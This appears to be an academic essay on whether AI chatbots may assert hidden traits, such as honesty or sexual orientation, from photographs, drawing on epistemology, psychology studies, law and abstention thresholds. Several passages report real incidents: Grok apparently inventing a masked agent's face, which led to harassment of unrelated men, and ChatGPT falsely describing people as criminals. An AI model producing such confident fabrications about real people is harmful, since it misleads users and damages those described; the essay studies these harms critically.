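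Sensitivity isn't enough either. *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011) repeats an example from a CIA training text about a pilot who identifies an attacking jet as Cambodian. He is right about 80% of the jets he sees, so if this one had been Vietnamese, he would probably have said so. But 85% of the jets in the area are Vietnamese, so there is only a 41% chance that this one was Cambodian. His belief is sensitive but more likely to be false than true. Enoch and colleagues allow for this, since they claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, all else being equal.

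A flat assertion therefore seems to need both a high probability and evidence that would have been different if the claim were false. The man's 90% score meets the first requirement, but whether it meets the second depends on what the classifier detected. If it detected how gay men on a dating site choose to present themselves, his orientation probably affected the picture, much as guilt affects a guilty look. If it detected the fixed shape of his face, the evidence is more like the fact that Jake is a man. Researchers still disagree about which of these the classifier detected, so a user who relied on the score couldn't tell whether it was good enough evidence for the assertion.

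### Whether all evidence is statistical

The eyewitness's testimony also looks statistical. Of every hundred buses she identifies as Blue Bus buses in similar conditions, about thirty will belong to other companies. If a frequency can never give knowledge, it seems that her testimony or a newspaper can't either.

Buchak replies that if the difference lay only in how we describe the evidence, then whether Jake deserves blame would also depend on the description, and we don't think it does. This shows how much we would have to give up, but not which description is right. Sensitivity gives a better answer, because what the witness would have said about another company's bus doesn't depend on how anyone describes her evidence. Philosophers disagree about the exact test. Michael Pardo prefers safety, which is roughly a test of whether a belief could easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre defend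 their own account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019).

A more practical objection is that insisting on knowledge can reduce accuracy. Enoch and colleagues ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts only when the court knows the accused is guilty, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of "fetishism". They instead defend the courts' caution by its effect on incentives. A court that convicts on attendance figures would convict John whether or not he bought a ticket, so it gives him no reason to buy one. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, agrees with them on one point, that reasons for belief unrelated to accuracy don't neatly show that statistical evidence is insufficient for legal responsibility.

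This objection is much weaker against a rule for chatbots. A court has to rule for one side, so excluding a statistic may lead it to decide more cases wrongly. A chatbot that declines to say "he is gay" can still report the 90%, so the user loses no information.

Other philosophers reject Williamson's rule itself. Kvanvig, in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, denies that knowledge is the norm of assertion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* lists several accounts on which the standard varies with context. Jennifer Lackey proposes the weaker norm that it need only be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim. She imagines a creationist teacher who tells her pupils that humans evolved, because she can see that the evidence supports it. The teacher doesn't believe the claim, so she doesn't know it, but she seems to have done nothing wrong by asserting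 it.

Lackey's norm suits AI systems better than Williamson's because it can apply to a speaker with no beliefs. But it allows few judgments about strangers that Williamson's forbids. If Buchak is right that a statistic alone usually doesn't make a belief reasonable, unhedged claims about hidden traits violate Lackey's weaker norm too. The argument therefore depends less on Williamson's rule than on whether a pattern in a group can justify a belief about one of its members.

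### The argument from stakes

A second argument is that the more seriously a false belief could wrong someone, the more evidence it needs. Calling a man a thief or outing him as gay could seriously wrong him, and a photograph rarely provides enough evidence for either. So a model shouldn't assert such things from a photograph, even at a probability that would be high enough for a claim about the weather.

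Moral encroachment is the view that moral considerations can affect how much evidence a belief needs. Its defenders often cite the case of John Hope Franklin, whom a white woman at the Cosmos Club mistook for an attendant. Gendler adds that Franklin was the club's first Black member and was hosting a dinner that night because he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom from President Clinton the next day. The racial make-up of the club's staff and members gave the woman's guess some statistical support. Mark Schroeder, who defends moral encroachment, argues that a false belief of this kind diminishes Franklin in a way that adds to a long history of injustice, so the woman needed more evidence than she had.

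Defenders of the view explain the extra requirement in different ways. According to Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder stress how bad it would be to be wrong. Sarah Moss holds that we should keep in mind that a person may differ from others in the same group. Renée Bolinger stresses the harm that builds up when many people make the same mistake, and distinguishes signals people may fairly rely on, such as an attendant's uniform, from ones they may not, such as race.

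Gardiner rejects moral encroachment and argues that ordinary standards of evidence already condemn the woman's belief. Franklin was not in uniform. He was about eighty, which would have been very old for an attendant, and he was probably behaving like a host. She ignored all this because she focused on his race. Even without those clues, her evidence would have supported only the belief that he was probably an attendant. Similarly, if 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we can conclude that it was probably yellow but not that it was yellow, even though a mistake would hurt nobody's feelings.

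Moral encroachment also has some odd results. It seems fine to believe that a randomly chosen person probably has brown eyes. Gardiner points out that brown-eyed people are overrepresented among the world's prisoners, so the evidence is even stronger for a randomly chosen prisoner. But the belief about the prisoner relates to a racial injustice, so moral encroachment may forbid it while allowing the belief with weaker support. She also imagines a teacher who believes that half his pupils will do better than average but refuses to form any belief about the rest, which may be kind but is poor reasoning.

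Gardiner is persuasive about Franklin, but a photograph can remove the clues her reply relies on. Suppose a user crops Franklin's suit out of a picture, leaving only his face, then tells a model it was taken at the Cosmos Club and asks whether he works there. Gardiner could still object to "he works there" as a conclusion from statistics alone. She would have less reason to object to "he probably works there", although she doubts that real evidence is often this thin. Moss and Basu think that even a belief about what is probable can wrong someone if it is based on such statistics, so their disagreement with Gardiner is mostly about hedged claims.

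Gendler thinks people in a society with racial inequalities may have to either ignore real base rates and judge less accurately, or learn them and keep suppressing the associations that come with them. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* quotes her conclusion that such a society seems "to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable", and offers a way to avoid it. Puddifoot (2019) describes the same apparent conflict, in which people who treat everyone alike may make judgments that don't reflect how traits are distributed. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* replies that people can learn such facts without having them come to mind if they arrange their surroundings so that nothing triggers the association.

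Gendler's own article gives a reason to doubt that the conflict is as common as it seems. She bets that readers guessed Franklin was Black as soon as they saw he had written a book called *From Slavery to Freedom*. They were right, but probably not because they knew the base rate. When she checked a list of the best books on the history of slavery, none of the seven authors was of African descent, as far as she could tell. So people may be relying on a stereotype when they believe they are respecting the statistics.

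The dispute about belief matters less for a model's answers than it first appears, because asserting something is an act. Even someone who thinks that only evidence can justify a belief can accept that a risky act needs more certainty than a harmless one. A doctor may believe that a patient has cancer and still wait for the biopsy before telling her. Gardiner's objections therefore do little to weaken the argument from stakes as a rule about what to say.

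Unlike the argument from knowledge, the argument from stakes applies differently to flattering and damaging claims. Calling the man in the jumper honest can't wrong him the way calling him dishonest can, though the user could lose a lot of money if she lends to him because of it.

### The argument that a belief can wrong someone

The third argument concerns the belief itself:

1. Believing something bad about a person on inadequate evidence can wrong them, even if nobody acts on the belief.
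2. A speaker who makes a flat assertion invites the listener to believe it.
3. A photograph is inadequate evidence of a hidden trait.
4. So a speaker who flatly asserts something bad about a person from a photograph invites the listener to wrong them.

Basu and Schroeder (2018) defend the first premise in *Doxastic Wronging* ("doxastic" means having to do with belief). They imagine someone who has struggled with alcohol and been sober for eight months. At a reception, another guest spills wine on this person's sleeve. The person's spouse smells it when they get home and concludes that the person has been drinking. The spouse could apologise for the look on her face, or for not asking first, but either apology would seem incomplete while she still believed it. Basu and Schroeder infer that the belief was a wrong in itself, separate from its causes and effects.

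The example is persuasive partly because the couple is married, and a spouse owes more trust than a passenger on a train does. But Basu and Schroeder also apply the idea to strangers. They argue that someone who crosses the street because they think a Black stranger is dangerous can't sincerely apologize for crossing if they still think so.

One objection is that we don't choose our beliefs, so they can't wrong anyone. Someone who sees rain can't help believing that it is raining, and a tornado doesn't wrong the owner of a house it destroys. Basu and Schroeder reply that evidence doesn't settle everything we believe. People can demand more proof of conclusions they dislike, as tobacco companies did with the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. If people can demand more proof for their own convenience, they can presumably do so out of fairness to someone else.

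It is also puzzling how a well-supported belief could wrong anyone. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, point out that moral considerations don't bear on whether a belief is true, and that they seem to add nothing if the belief already falls short as a judgment of the truth. Basu and Schroeder accept that the spouse would owe no apology if her belief met every standard of evidence. They avoid the puzzle by arguing that a belief needs more evidence when its moral stakes are higher. Their version of the third argument therefore depends on moral encroachment, so Gardiner's objections apply to it too. Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, later separated moral encroachment, as a claim about justification, from the idea that beliefs can wrong people, which she treated as a claim about the part beliefs play in relationships.

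*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects the first premise altogether, but allows that some related ideas can be kept. For example, the spouse's failure to ask might explain much of the hurt. The wine example doesn't settle the matter, because she could hardly apologise sincerely for failing to ask while still convinced of the answer.

### Whether a chatbot asserts or believes anything

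These arguments are about speakers and believers, and a chatbot may be neither. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes deep disagreement about whether language models have human-like capacities or only match shallow patterns. If a model has no beliefs, it can't wrong the man in the jumper by believing something about him.

Having good evidence about a person doesn't settle whether an AI system can assert anything about him. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that AI systems can make assertions. On this view, a model with no access to a calendar makes an assertion when it tells a user that the meeting is at three, and it presents itself as able to know this. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) find strong reasons both for and against this view, and propose that chatbots are "proto-assertors", which do something close to, but not quite, asserting.

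The main objection is that asserting something means answering for it. A person who calls a neighbour a thief may have to give reasons, take it back, or lose people's trust. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) accepts that this accountability cannot pass to machines. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes a model as inheriting traces of human testimony without being a speaker who takes responsibility. It also discusses Ruyant's proposal that a chatbot's output is a prop in a game of make-believe, like a line in a play. But Ruyant grants that the text becomes news or science when people adopt it as their own, and a user who refuses to lend a man money because of a chatbot's answer is treating that answer as a real claim about him.

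Even on the most sceptical view, that LLM outputs mean nothing, the practical problem remains. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends that view but accepts that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from these outputs. Presumably they can gain false beliefs in the same way. If a user reads "he is dishonest" on the screen and accepts it, the user now believes it about the man, whether or not anybody asserted it.

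The duty then falls on people. The user forms the belief, and she may have information that the model lacks, such as where she took the picture or how the man has treated her. On the third argument, any wrong in the belief is hers and not the developer's, because Basu and Schroeder locate it in the belief rather than in the acts that lead up to it. But the developer has an ordinary duty not to lead users into that wrong, and more power to prevent it, because it decides how the model responds to such questions and how sure the answers sound. Bolinger's concern about accumulated mistakes applies especially to the developer, since one model may give a thousand users the same wrong answer about a face, whereas strangers judging it for themselves may make different mistakes.

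Users usually can't check an AI's claim about another person, and the person being judged, who could, isn't there. That makes it less convincing for developers to reply that users are adults who can judge an answer for themselves than it would be for a film recommendation. Gardiner suggests that it may be acceptable to hold a belief based on weak evidence if one is ready to drop it when better evidence appears. But a passenger who reads that the man opposite is ill, then gets off at the next stop, will never see better evidence.

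### What each argument permits

The model may decline to answer under all three arguments, because none of them gives it a reason to answer. Anyone who thinks it should answer needs a different reason, such as the user's safety.

Hedged claims are harder to assess, because "he is probably dishonest" is itself an assertion. Under Williamson's rule, the speaker has to know that the man is probably dishonest. If a man flagged by a model has a 13% chance of being gay, that doesn't justify saying that he probably is. It is true that he may be, but that was true before anyone looked at him, and a listener will assume there was some reason to mention it. The argument from stakes permits a hedge only if the evidence also gives enough support to what the listener will probably take it to mean, and for Moss and Basu even that may not be enough. "Many people would find this face trustworthy" is easier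 to justify under all three arguments, if it is true, because it is about viewers, and their ratings can support it.

A stated probability suits the third argument best. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) argues that beliefs can wrong people but credences can't, partly because forming a belief closes the question while adjusting a credence leaves it open. On that view, a user who reads "13%" and adopts that credence wrongs nobody. But she may treat the number as a yes, and Buchak suspects that even betting on a person's guilt harms them in the same way as condemning them.

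According to the argument from knowledge, a model may state a probability only if it knows that probability. To know the probability that someone has a particular sexual orientation, it needs a base rate for the right group and a classifier tested on people like that person. No one has a criterion for honesty to test a classifier against, so a model that said "70% likely to be honest" would be asserting something it doesn't know, just as it would by saying "he is honest".

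## How a confident wrong description harms the person described

A woman is thinking of lending money to the man in the dark jumper. She shows his photograph to a chatbot, and it answers that he is dishonest. Basu and Schroeder argue that believing this would itself wrong him. Whether or not they are right, he suffers a more tangible harm if she refuses the loan because of it. If he knew what she had read, he could show her that he has always repaid his debts, but she will probably just tell him that she has changed her mind.

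Any step in this story could fail. She might not believe a chatbot about a man's character, or she might believe it and lend him the money anyway. Researchers have tested these steps separately, mostly with much less at stake than a real loan.

### Whether people believe a machine about a face

People give more weight to an opinion about faces when they think it comes from AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed volunteers twelve faces at a time and asked whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. The volunteers then saw a second answer and could change their own. The researchers varied the real source of the second answer and what they told the volunteers about it. The table shows how often people switched when the second answer contradicted theirs, with 50 volunteers in each group.

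| Real source of the second answer | Labelled as AI | Labelled as a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 33% | 17% |
| Another person | 32% | 11% |

The label accounts for most of the difference, since human answers labelled as AI were almost as persuasive as real AI answers. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) found a similar effect in conversations about an upcoming personal decision. Participants more often treated their partner as an oracle when they believed it was an AI system rather than a person, although it was always a language model.

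The AI system in the faces experiment was biased towards "sad", and the volunteers gradually picked up the bias. They called about half of the groups of faces sad at first, and 61% by the last block of trials, where they gave these answers before seeing the system's answer for that group. In a related experiment with moving dots, people thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

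These volunteers lost nothing by switching, and they had little reason to trust their own answer after glimpsing twelve faces. Someone who has known the man in the jumper for years would presumably be harder to sway.

In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, Futami, Yanase and colleagues (2022) showed 44 Japanese students a video of a politician attacking her opponents, then played it again with an emotion score that they attributed to AI. They had rigged the score to average either 5 or 50 out of 100. Students who saw the lower score came away with a more negative view of her emotions, expression and words, but neither group's ratings changed by a statistically significant amount between viewings. In a second experiment, 36 students watched a cheerful runner, and a low score did significantly worsen the impressions of those who saw it. The effect seems real but modest, and it extended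 beyond the emotion that the score described.

No one lost anything in either experiment. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) studied accusations that put the accused person's bonus at risk. People wrote true and false statements about their weekend plans, and each of 2,040 judges read one statement and decided whether to accuse its writer of lying. The judges knew that half of the statements were lies. Some of them could use an algorithm that classified 67% of the statements correctly. The table converts the published percentages into counts for three groups of 510 judges.

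| Group | Accusations | Accusations against truthful authors |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 98 | 58 |
| Everyone saw the algorithm's verdict | 155 | 61 |
| Judges could pay five pence for the verdict | 162 | 79 |

Without the algorithm, people accused far fewer authors than the about 255 who were lying. When everyone saw its prediction, accusations rose by more than half, and almost all of the extra ones were correct. This is a fair argument for giving people a reasonably accurate tool.

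The third group is more like people who consult a chatbot, because they had to ask for the algorithm's verdict. About a third of them did, and when the algorithm classified the statement as a lie, 85% made the accusation, compared with 40% of judges who got the same verdict without asking. The people who asked don't seem to have been more inclined to accuse in the first place. In a fourth group, where the researchers withheld the verdict from everyone who asked for it, the askers accused only slightly more often than the others, and that difference could be chance. The rise in false accusations from 58 to 79 could also be chance, though only just.

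These judges were reading text, and the algorithm had learned to detect lies in text better than chance. The accuracy of an algorithm that judged honesty from faces would be much closer to 50%. If it were exactly 50%, and half the people were lying, half of the extra accusations would be against people who had told the truth.

### Whether a face changes what people decide

The best-known evidence that faces affect serious decisions comes from John Paul Wilson and Nicholas Rule's *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes* (2015). They matched 371 men on death row in Florida (226 white and 145 Black) by age and race with 371 men serving life sentences, also for first-degree murder. An online panel of 208 American adults rated photographs of the men for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 8. The less trustworthy a man looked, the more likely he was to be on death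 row, even after Wilson and Rule controlled for attractiveness, facial maturity and face width.

Wilson and Rule tested whether the men on death row looked less trustworthy because they had committed worse murders. They repeated the study with 37 people whom courts had convicted and later exonerated, and those sentenced to death again looked less trustworthy than those sentenced to life.

The study has several weaknesses. Scientific American's *Convicts with Untrustworthy, Aggressive Faces more Likely to Get Death Penalty* points out that the jurors never saw these photographs, which the prisons took after sentencing. Life on death row may change how a man looks. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Trustworthiness of an Inmate's Face May Seal His Fate*, the raters didn't know that the men were prisoners. But KVPR (2015), a Californian public radio station, reported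 that the prison uniforms were visible, so the raters could probably guess. The sample of exonerated people was also small, at 37.

Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Kramer and Gardner (2019), in *Facial trustworthiness and criminal sentencing*, tried three times, using the original photographs, then several photographs of each man, then a larger set of men. They found little support for the link each time, and the choice of photograph clearly affected the ratings. Hong, Chua and Freeman (2023), in *Reducing Facial Stereotype Bias in Consequential Social Judgments*, found a small link in 400 of the original photographs, all of white men. When a rater scored a man one standard deviation higher on trustworthiness, his odds of being on death row were 6% lower, which would reduce an even chance to about 48.5%. Single ratings are noisy, so the average of many raters would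 show a stronger link. But because this study reused the original photographs, it can't show that the result holds for other prisoners.

Mock trials don't settle the question either. In *Effects of Male Defendants' Attractiveness and Trustworthiness on Simulated Judicial Decisions*, participants who found a defendant more trustworthy were less likely to convict him of a swindle, but some may have trusted a man's face less because they had already decided he was guilty. In *The relationship between facial attractiveness and perceived guilt across types of crime*, Kramer, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) used silent clips of 60 men testifying in real courtrooms and found no clear effect of attractiveness on ratings of guilt.

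The effect of faces on death sentences remains doubtful, but there is stronger evidence that they influence whom people lend to and interview, because researchers have changed the face and kept everything else the same. In the Zurich trust games, where sending money is much like making an unsecured loan, the odds that a student would send a man money were 2.7 times higher when software had made his face look more trustworthy. Kramer and colleagues cite a 2013 field experiment in which Florencia López Bóo and others sent fictitious CVs with photographs to employers in Buenos Aires. Applicants with attractive faces got 36% more replies.

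Telling decision-makers that looks are a poor guide may not be enough to protect the person judged. Hong and colleagues list earlier experiments in which people kept relying on faces after learning that faces don't predict trustworthiness. They had more success with training that paired trustworthy-looking faces with bad behaviour and untrustworthy-looking faces with good behaviour, until the stereotype stopped being useful.

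### One error in many places

Suppose a reliable man applies for ten jobs, and each recruiter has a 30% chance of deciding from his photograph that he is unreliable and rejecting him. If the recruiters judge independently, about three will reject him on average, and the chance that all ten do is about six in a million. If they all use the same model, which has the same 30% error rate and always gives the same answer for the same photograph, the average is still three rejections. But seven in ten such men are not rejected at all, while the other three are rejected by all ten recruiters, with no sign that a single error caused every rejection.

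The contrast between recruiters and a chatbot is less stark in practice. Recruiters aren't independent, since they share stereotypes, and a chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question. But two people often disagree about the same face (the correlations between individual Dutch students' judgments were at most 0.28), so a man whom one recruiter misjudges still has a chance with others.

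Consulting a different model may not help him much. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* tested 43 CLIP models from three families and found that each family most closely reproduced the impressions that people share most widely. Models from different developers are thus likely to repeat the same popular prejudices, and a user who gets the same judgment from two of them may mistake the agreement for confirmation. The models in that study are old, and current chatbots may differ more from one another.

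Training can also turn a slight human bias into a confident judgment. Glickman and Sharot trained an AI system on the answers of volunteers who had called 53% of groups of faces sad, when half of them were. The trained system called 65% sad. The researchers then trained it on labels that were random except that 53% of them were "sad", and it called every group sad. If the labels have nothing to do with the faces, a system rewarded for matching them does best by always giving the more common answer. Honesty labels would have almost as little connection to the faces. A system trained on them could turn a few raters' slight distrust of a certain kind of face into "untrustworthy" every time, with a percentage that would look like a measurement to users.

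A wrong description can also lead the person described to act in ways that seem to confirm it. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid had pairs of students talk by telephone. Each man saw a photograph of an attractive or unattractive woman and wrongly believed she was the one on the line. Other people, who heard recordings of only the women's side of the calls, found the women friendlier and more sociable when the man had seen an attractive face. The men had spoken differently because of what they expected, and the women had responded in kind. In the same way, a manager who has read that a new colleague is cold may speak coldly to them and get a cold reply.

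The woman with the loan will see even less. If she had lent the money and the man had repaid it, she would have learned that the chatbot was wrong. Because she refused, he never gets the chance to repay, and she can't tell whether the warning was correct.

### Who is misjudged most often

A model that has learned a stereotype will be wrong most often about people who look like the stereotype but don't fit it. Kramer and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which prisoners with more typically African features had received harsher sentences, whatever their race. The CLIP paper reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo associated white people more strongly with looking electable, attractive and happy. A Black applicant is therefore more likely to start from an unfavourable description, though the size of the disadvantage will depend on the model and the question.

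People whose faces move or look different are especially likely to be described wrongly. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the muscles of the face, and many people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition present from birth, can't smile. A model that associates smiling with warmth would tend to describe them as cold. Someone who meets them can hear warmth in their voices, which a photograph doesn't capture. Film-makers have also given scars to so many villains that a model trained on pictures and captions from the web has probably learned to associate scars with villainy.

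AI systems may also make the same error about a person repeatedly. A woman with facial paralysis, for example, has the same expression in every photograph, so she can't switch to a friendlier one if she is misjudged, as most people could.

### False names and false traits

A system can misidentify a person or misjudge what they are like. Most of the cases reported in the news are misidentifications.

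On 7 January 2026, an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, 37. Witnesses' videos showed the agent wearing a mask, and users of X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "unmask" him. Grok appears to have produced the picture of a bare-faced man that then spread online. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent involved in shooting* quotes an expert who warns that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details. The name Steve Grove soon circulated with the picture. NPR (2026) could not establish where the name came from, so it may not have come from Grok.

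At least two men with that name became targets, though neither had anything to do with the shooting. One was Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and woke to find people attacking his Facebook page. The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. The fact-checker Loreben Tuquero (2026) confirmed in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent in fatal Minneapolis shooting* that the pictures were fake. The model could not have recovered the agent's real face, but it drew one in enough detail that people tried to find the man pictured.

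Police use of face recognition has led to more serious harm, including wrongful arrests. In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint while she was looking after four young children. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million lawsuit* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

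Cases in which a system attributes a false trait to someone are harder to find. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado filed a complaint for a deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for a promotion at Intuit. It alleged that Intuit turned her down after an automated video interview on HireVue's platform, and that the feedback told her to practise "active listening". Both companies rejected the complaint, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI scoring in the interview. If the allegation is right, the system treated a disability as a character flaw, though it could have based this on her speech as well as her appearance.

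The shortage of such cases doesn't show that false traits do less damage than false identifications. Facts can expose a false identification. Steven Grove could point out that he lives in another state and has 20 inches of hair. Someone described as looking dishonest has no similar fact to cite, and an applicant who gets no reply doesn't learn that anyone consulted a chatbot, so newspapers have nothing to report.

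### When the description is correct

A correct description can also do harm. Suppose the man in the jumper is gay and has told nobody, and his cousin shows the photograph to a chatbot, which answers "gay". If the cousin repeats this to the family, the man may lose his home, and in the dozens of countries that criminalise gay sex he could go to prison. Because the answer is true, he can't disprove it, so he has to either lie or admit it at a time he didn't choose.

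If an AI system says a man is gay based on his appearance and his family believes it, the answer could ruin him just as easily if he were straight. Better accuracy wouldn't remove this harm. More of it would fall on gay people, and listeners would be more likely to believe the answer. Guesses about illness, pregnancy and immigration status raise the same problem.

### The objection that people judge faces anyway

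The woman with the loan would have formed an impression of the man without any help. If people judge faces within a tenth of a second and act on those judgments, a chatbot that does the same may seem to add little. It could even improve people's judgment, since volunteers who worked with an accurate algorithm in Glickman and Sharot's moving-dots experiment later made smaller errors in their own estimates.

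That benefit depended on the algorithm being accurate, and nobody has shown that any system can judge honesty from a face with useful accuracy. A chatbot gives her a second opinion that seems independent of her own impression. Without it, her unease about his face might have stayed a vague feeling that she was willing to overrule. When the chatbot's output matches that feeling, she seems to have a reason to distrust him, although the model probably learned its impression from people like her.

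The experiment on lying suggests that people normally hesitate to accuse others of lying. Judges who knew that half of the statements were lies still accused only 19% of the people who wrote them. Von Schenk and colleagues think people are cautious partly because a false accusation can harm the accuser, and that an algorithm may let accusers feel less accountable. If so, the fact that people already judge faces privately is a poor reason to give them an algorithm to blame when they act on those judgments.

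The objection is right that models should not be compared with perfect judges. Where recruiters already choose by looks, a model that ignored faces would be an improvement, and even a biased one might be no worse than the person it replaced. But a model's advantage over people has to be shown for each use, and Lehr and colleagues found signs that models are more biased towards competent-looking faces than people are.

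### What the person described can do about it

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are wrong. People can ask a company what data it holds about them and demand corrections. These rights work well for a wrong date of birth, but to correct "he is dishonest", the man would have to show that he is honest, and there is no agreed criterion for honesty. He would also have to know that the chatbot had described him that way. The regulation doesn't cover what private individuals do for purely personal purposes, so his claim would normally be against the company that runs the chatbot, not the woman who asked.

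The Austrian privacy group noyb has used the accuracy rule to challenge chatbots. In March 2025 it complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT about himself. The answer falsely stated that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, alongside true details such as his home town. The complaint concerned text about a named man, and he found the error only because he had asked the question himself. People judged from their appearance rarely make the request themselves, so they are less likely to discover an error.

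Another part of the regulation may help the man whose cousin outed him, even though the accuracy requirement does not. It gives special protection to data about sexual orientation and health, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection covers information from which somebody could deduce a person's orientation. A company generally needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to process such data, so even a correct guess can be unlawful.

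Defamation law deals with false statements that damage a reputation. The person suing usually has to show that the statement reached someone else, was about him, and made a factual claim. "He stole from his employer" could qualify, but a court might treat "he looks dishonest to me" as opinion. Truth is generally a defence, so the outed man would have no case here either.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT generated a false statement, in response to a journalist, that he stood accused of embezzling money. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company. Its reasons included the warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong and the fact that the journalist had not believed the answer, so it had not damaged Walters's reputation with him. A developer would find it harder to defend a case in which the reader believed a confident answer.

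It may be easier to sue whoever acted on the answer. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective can still win at trial, and the rule binds the police, not private lenders or employers. Osorio also had advantages that the man in the jumper lacks. He knew that he had been arrested, could find out why, and could prove where he had been.

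## Refusing, hedging, describing or giving a probability

Most people whom a chatbot misdescribes never learn what it wrote, so they can't sue or ask for a correction. The best protection for the man in the dark jumper is a careful answer. A model that receives his photograph and the question "Is he honest?" can respond in at least five ways.

| Response | Example | What the user learns about his honesty |
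|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "Nobody can tell that from a photograph." | That the picture can't settle it |
| Describe | "He is smiling slightly and looking at the camera." | Nothing |
| Report an impression | "Many people would probably find this face trustworthy." | How other people may react to him |
| Hedge | "He may well be honest." | Unclear |
| Give a probability with its basis | "People with more trustworthy-looking faces than average turn out to be more trustworthy than average about 54% of the time, against 50% by chance." | How little his face adds |

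A refusal works best when it gives a reason. If the model only says "I can't help with that", the user may think that the company has forbidden an answer the model could otherwise give. A description can imply a judgment through the details it includes. If a user asks whether a man in a photo is honest, "He has narrow eyes and isn't quite looking at the camera" would sound like a no. It is easier to support a statement about how honest he looks to people, since current models predict people's impressions fairly well, but the user may still take it as an answer about whether he is honest.

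The 54% in the last row is based on the correlation of 0.14 from the meta-analysis by Foo and colleagues. Shortening it to "54% honest" would turn a weak result about groups into a strange claim about one man.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer brings a benefit B, a wrong answer has a cost C, and silence brings neither. If the answer has a probability p of being right, its expected value is pB − (1 − p)C. This is above zero only when

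p > C/(C + B)

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, then C = 9B and the threshold is 9B/10B, or 90%. At 90% confidence, ten answers produce on average nine units of benefit and nine of harm, so the speaker breaks even. At 80%, they produce eight units of benefit and eighteen of harm. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces rules of this kind to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should decline to decide.

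Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose the same rule for testing language models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a mistake or "I don't know", so a guess can gain points but never lose them. Under their proposal, the instructions would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, which corresponds to C = 9B. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a gain of 1 − t and a loss of t, which gives the same threshold. It cautions that such a rule rewards a model for knowing how likely it is to be right but doesn't ensure that the model knows this.

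Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties for wrong answers would ideally reflect the real harm those answers cause, but consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the question and the users, so they settle for somewhat arbitrary confidence thresholds. But a developer deciding how a chatbot should answer questions about strangers can't avoid estimating the harm, because any policy on when to answer implies an estimate.

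The model doesn't always need a precise probability to apply the rule. Even among people whose faces look two standard deviations more trustworthy than average, only about 61% are more trustworthy than the median person. If the threshold for saying "he is trustworthy" is anywhere near 90%, the probability based on his face won't reach it.

### Counting the costs to the person in the photograph

Suppose the woman who is thinking of lending the man money saves one unit if she is correctly warned that he is dishonest, and loses one unit in interest if the warning is false. If we count only her interests, the threshold for warning her is a 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, probability that he is dishonest. But a false warning also deprives an honest man of the loan, which may be worth eight units to him. The total loss from a false warning is then nine units, which raises the threshold to 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

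Suppose a chatbot gives a hundred such warnings, each 60% likely to be right. The lenders gain 60 units and lose 40, a net gain of 20, so they have good reason to like the chatbot. But the 40 honest borrowers lose 320 units in total. The numbers are invented, but leaving out the borrowers' losses would always make the threshold too low.

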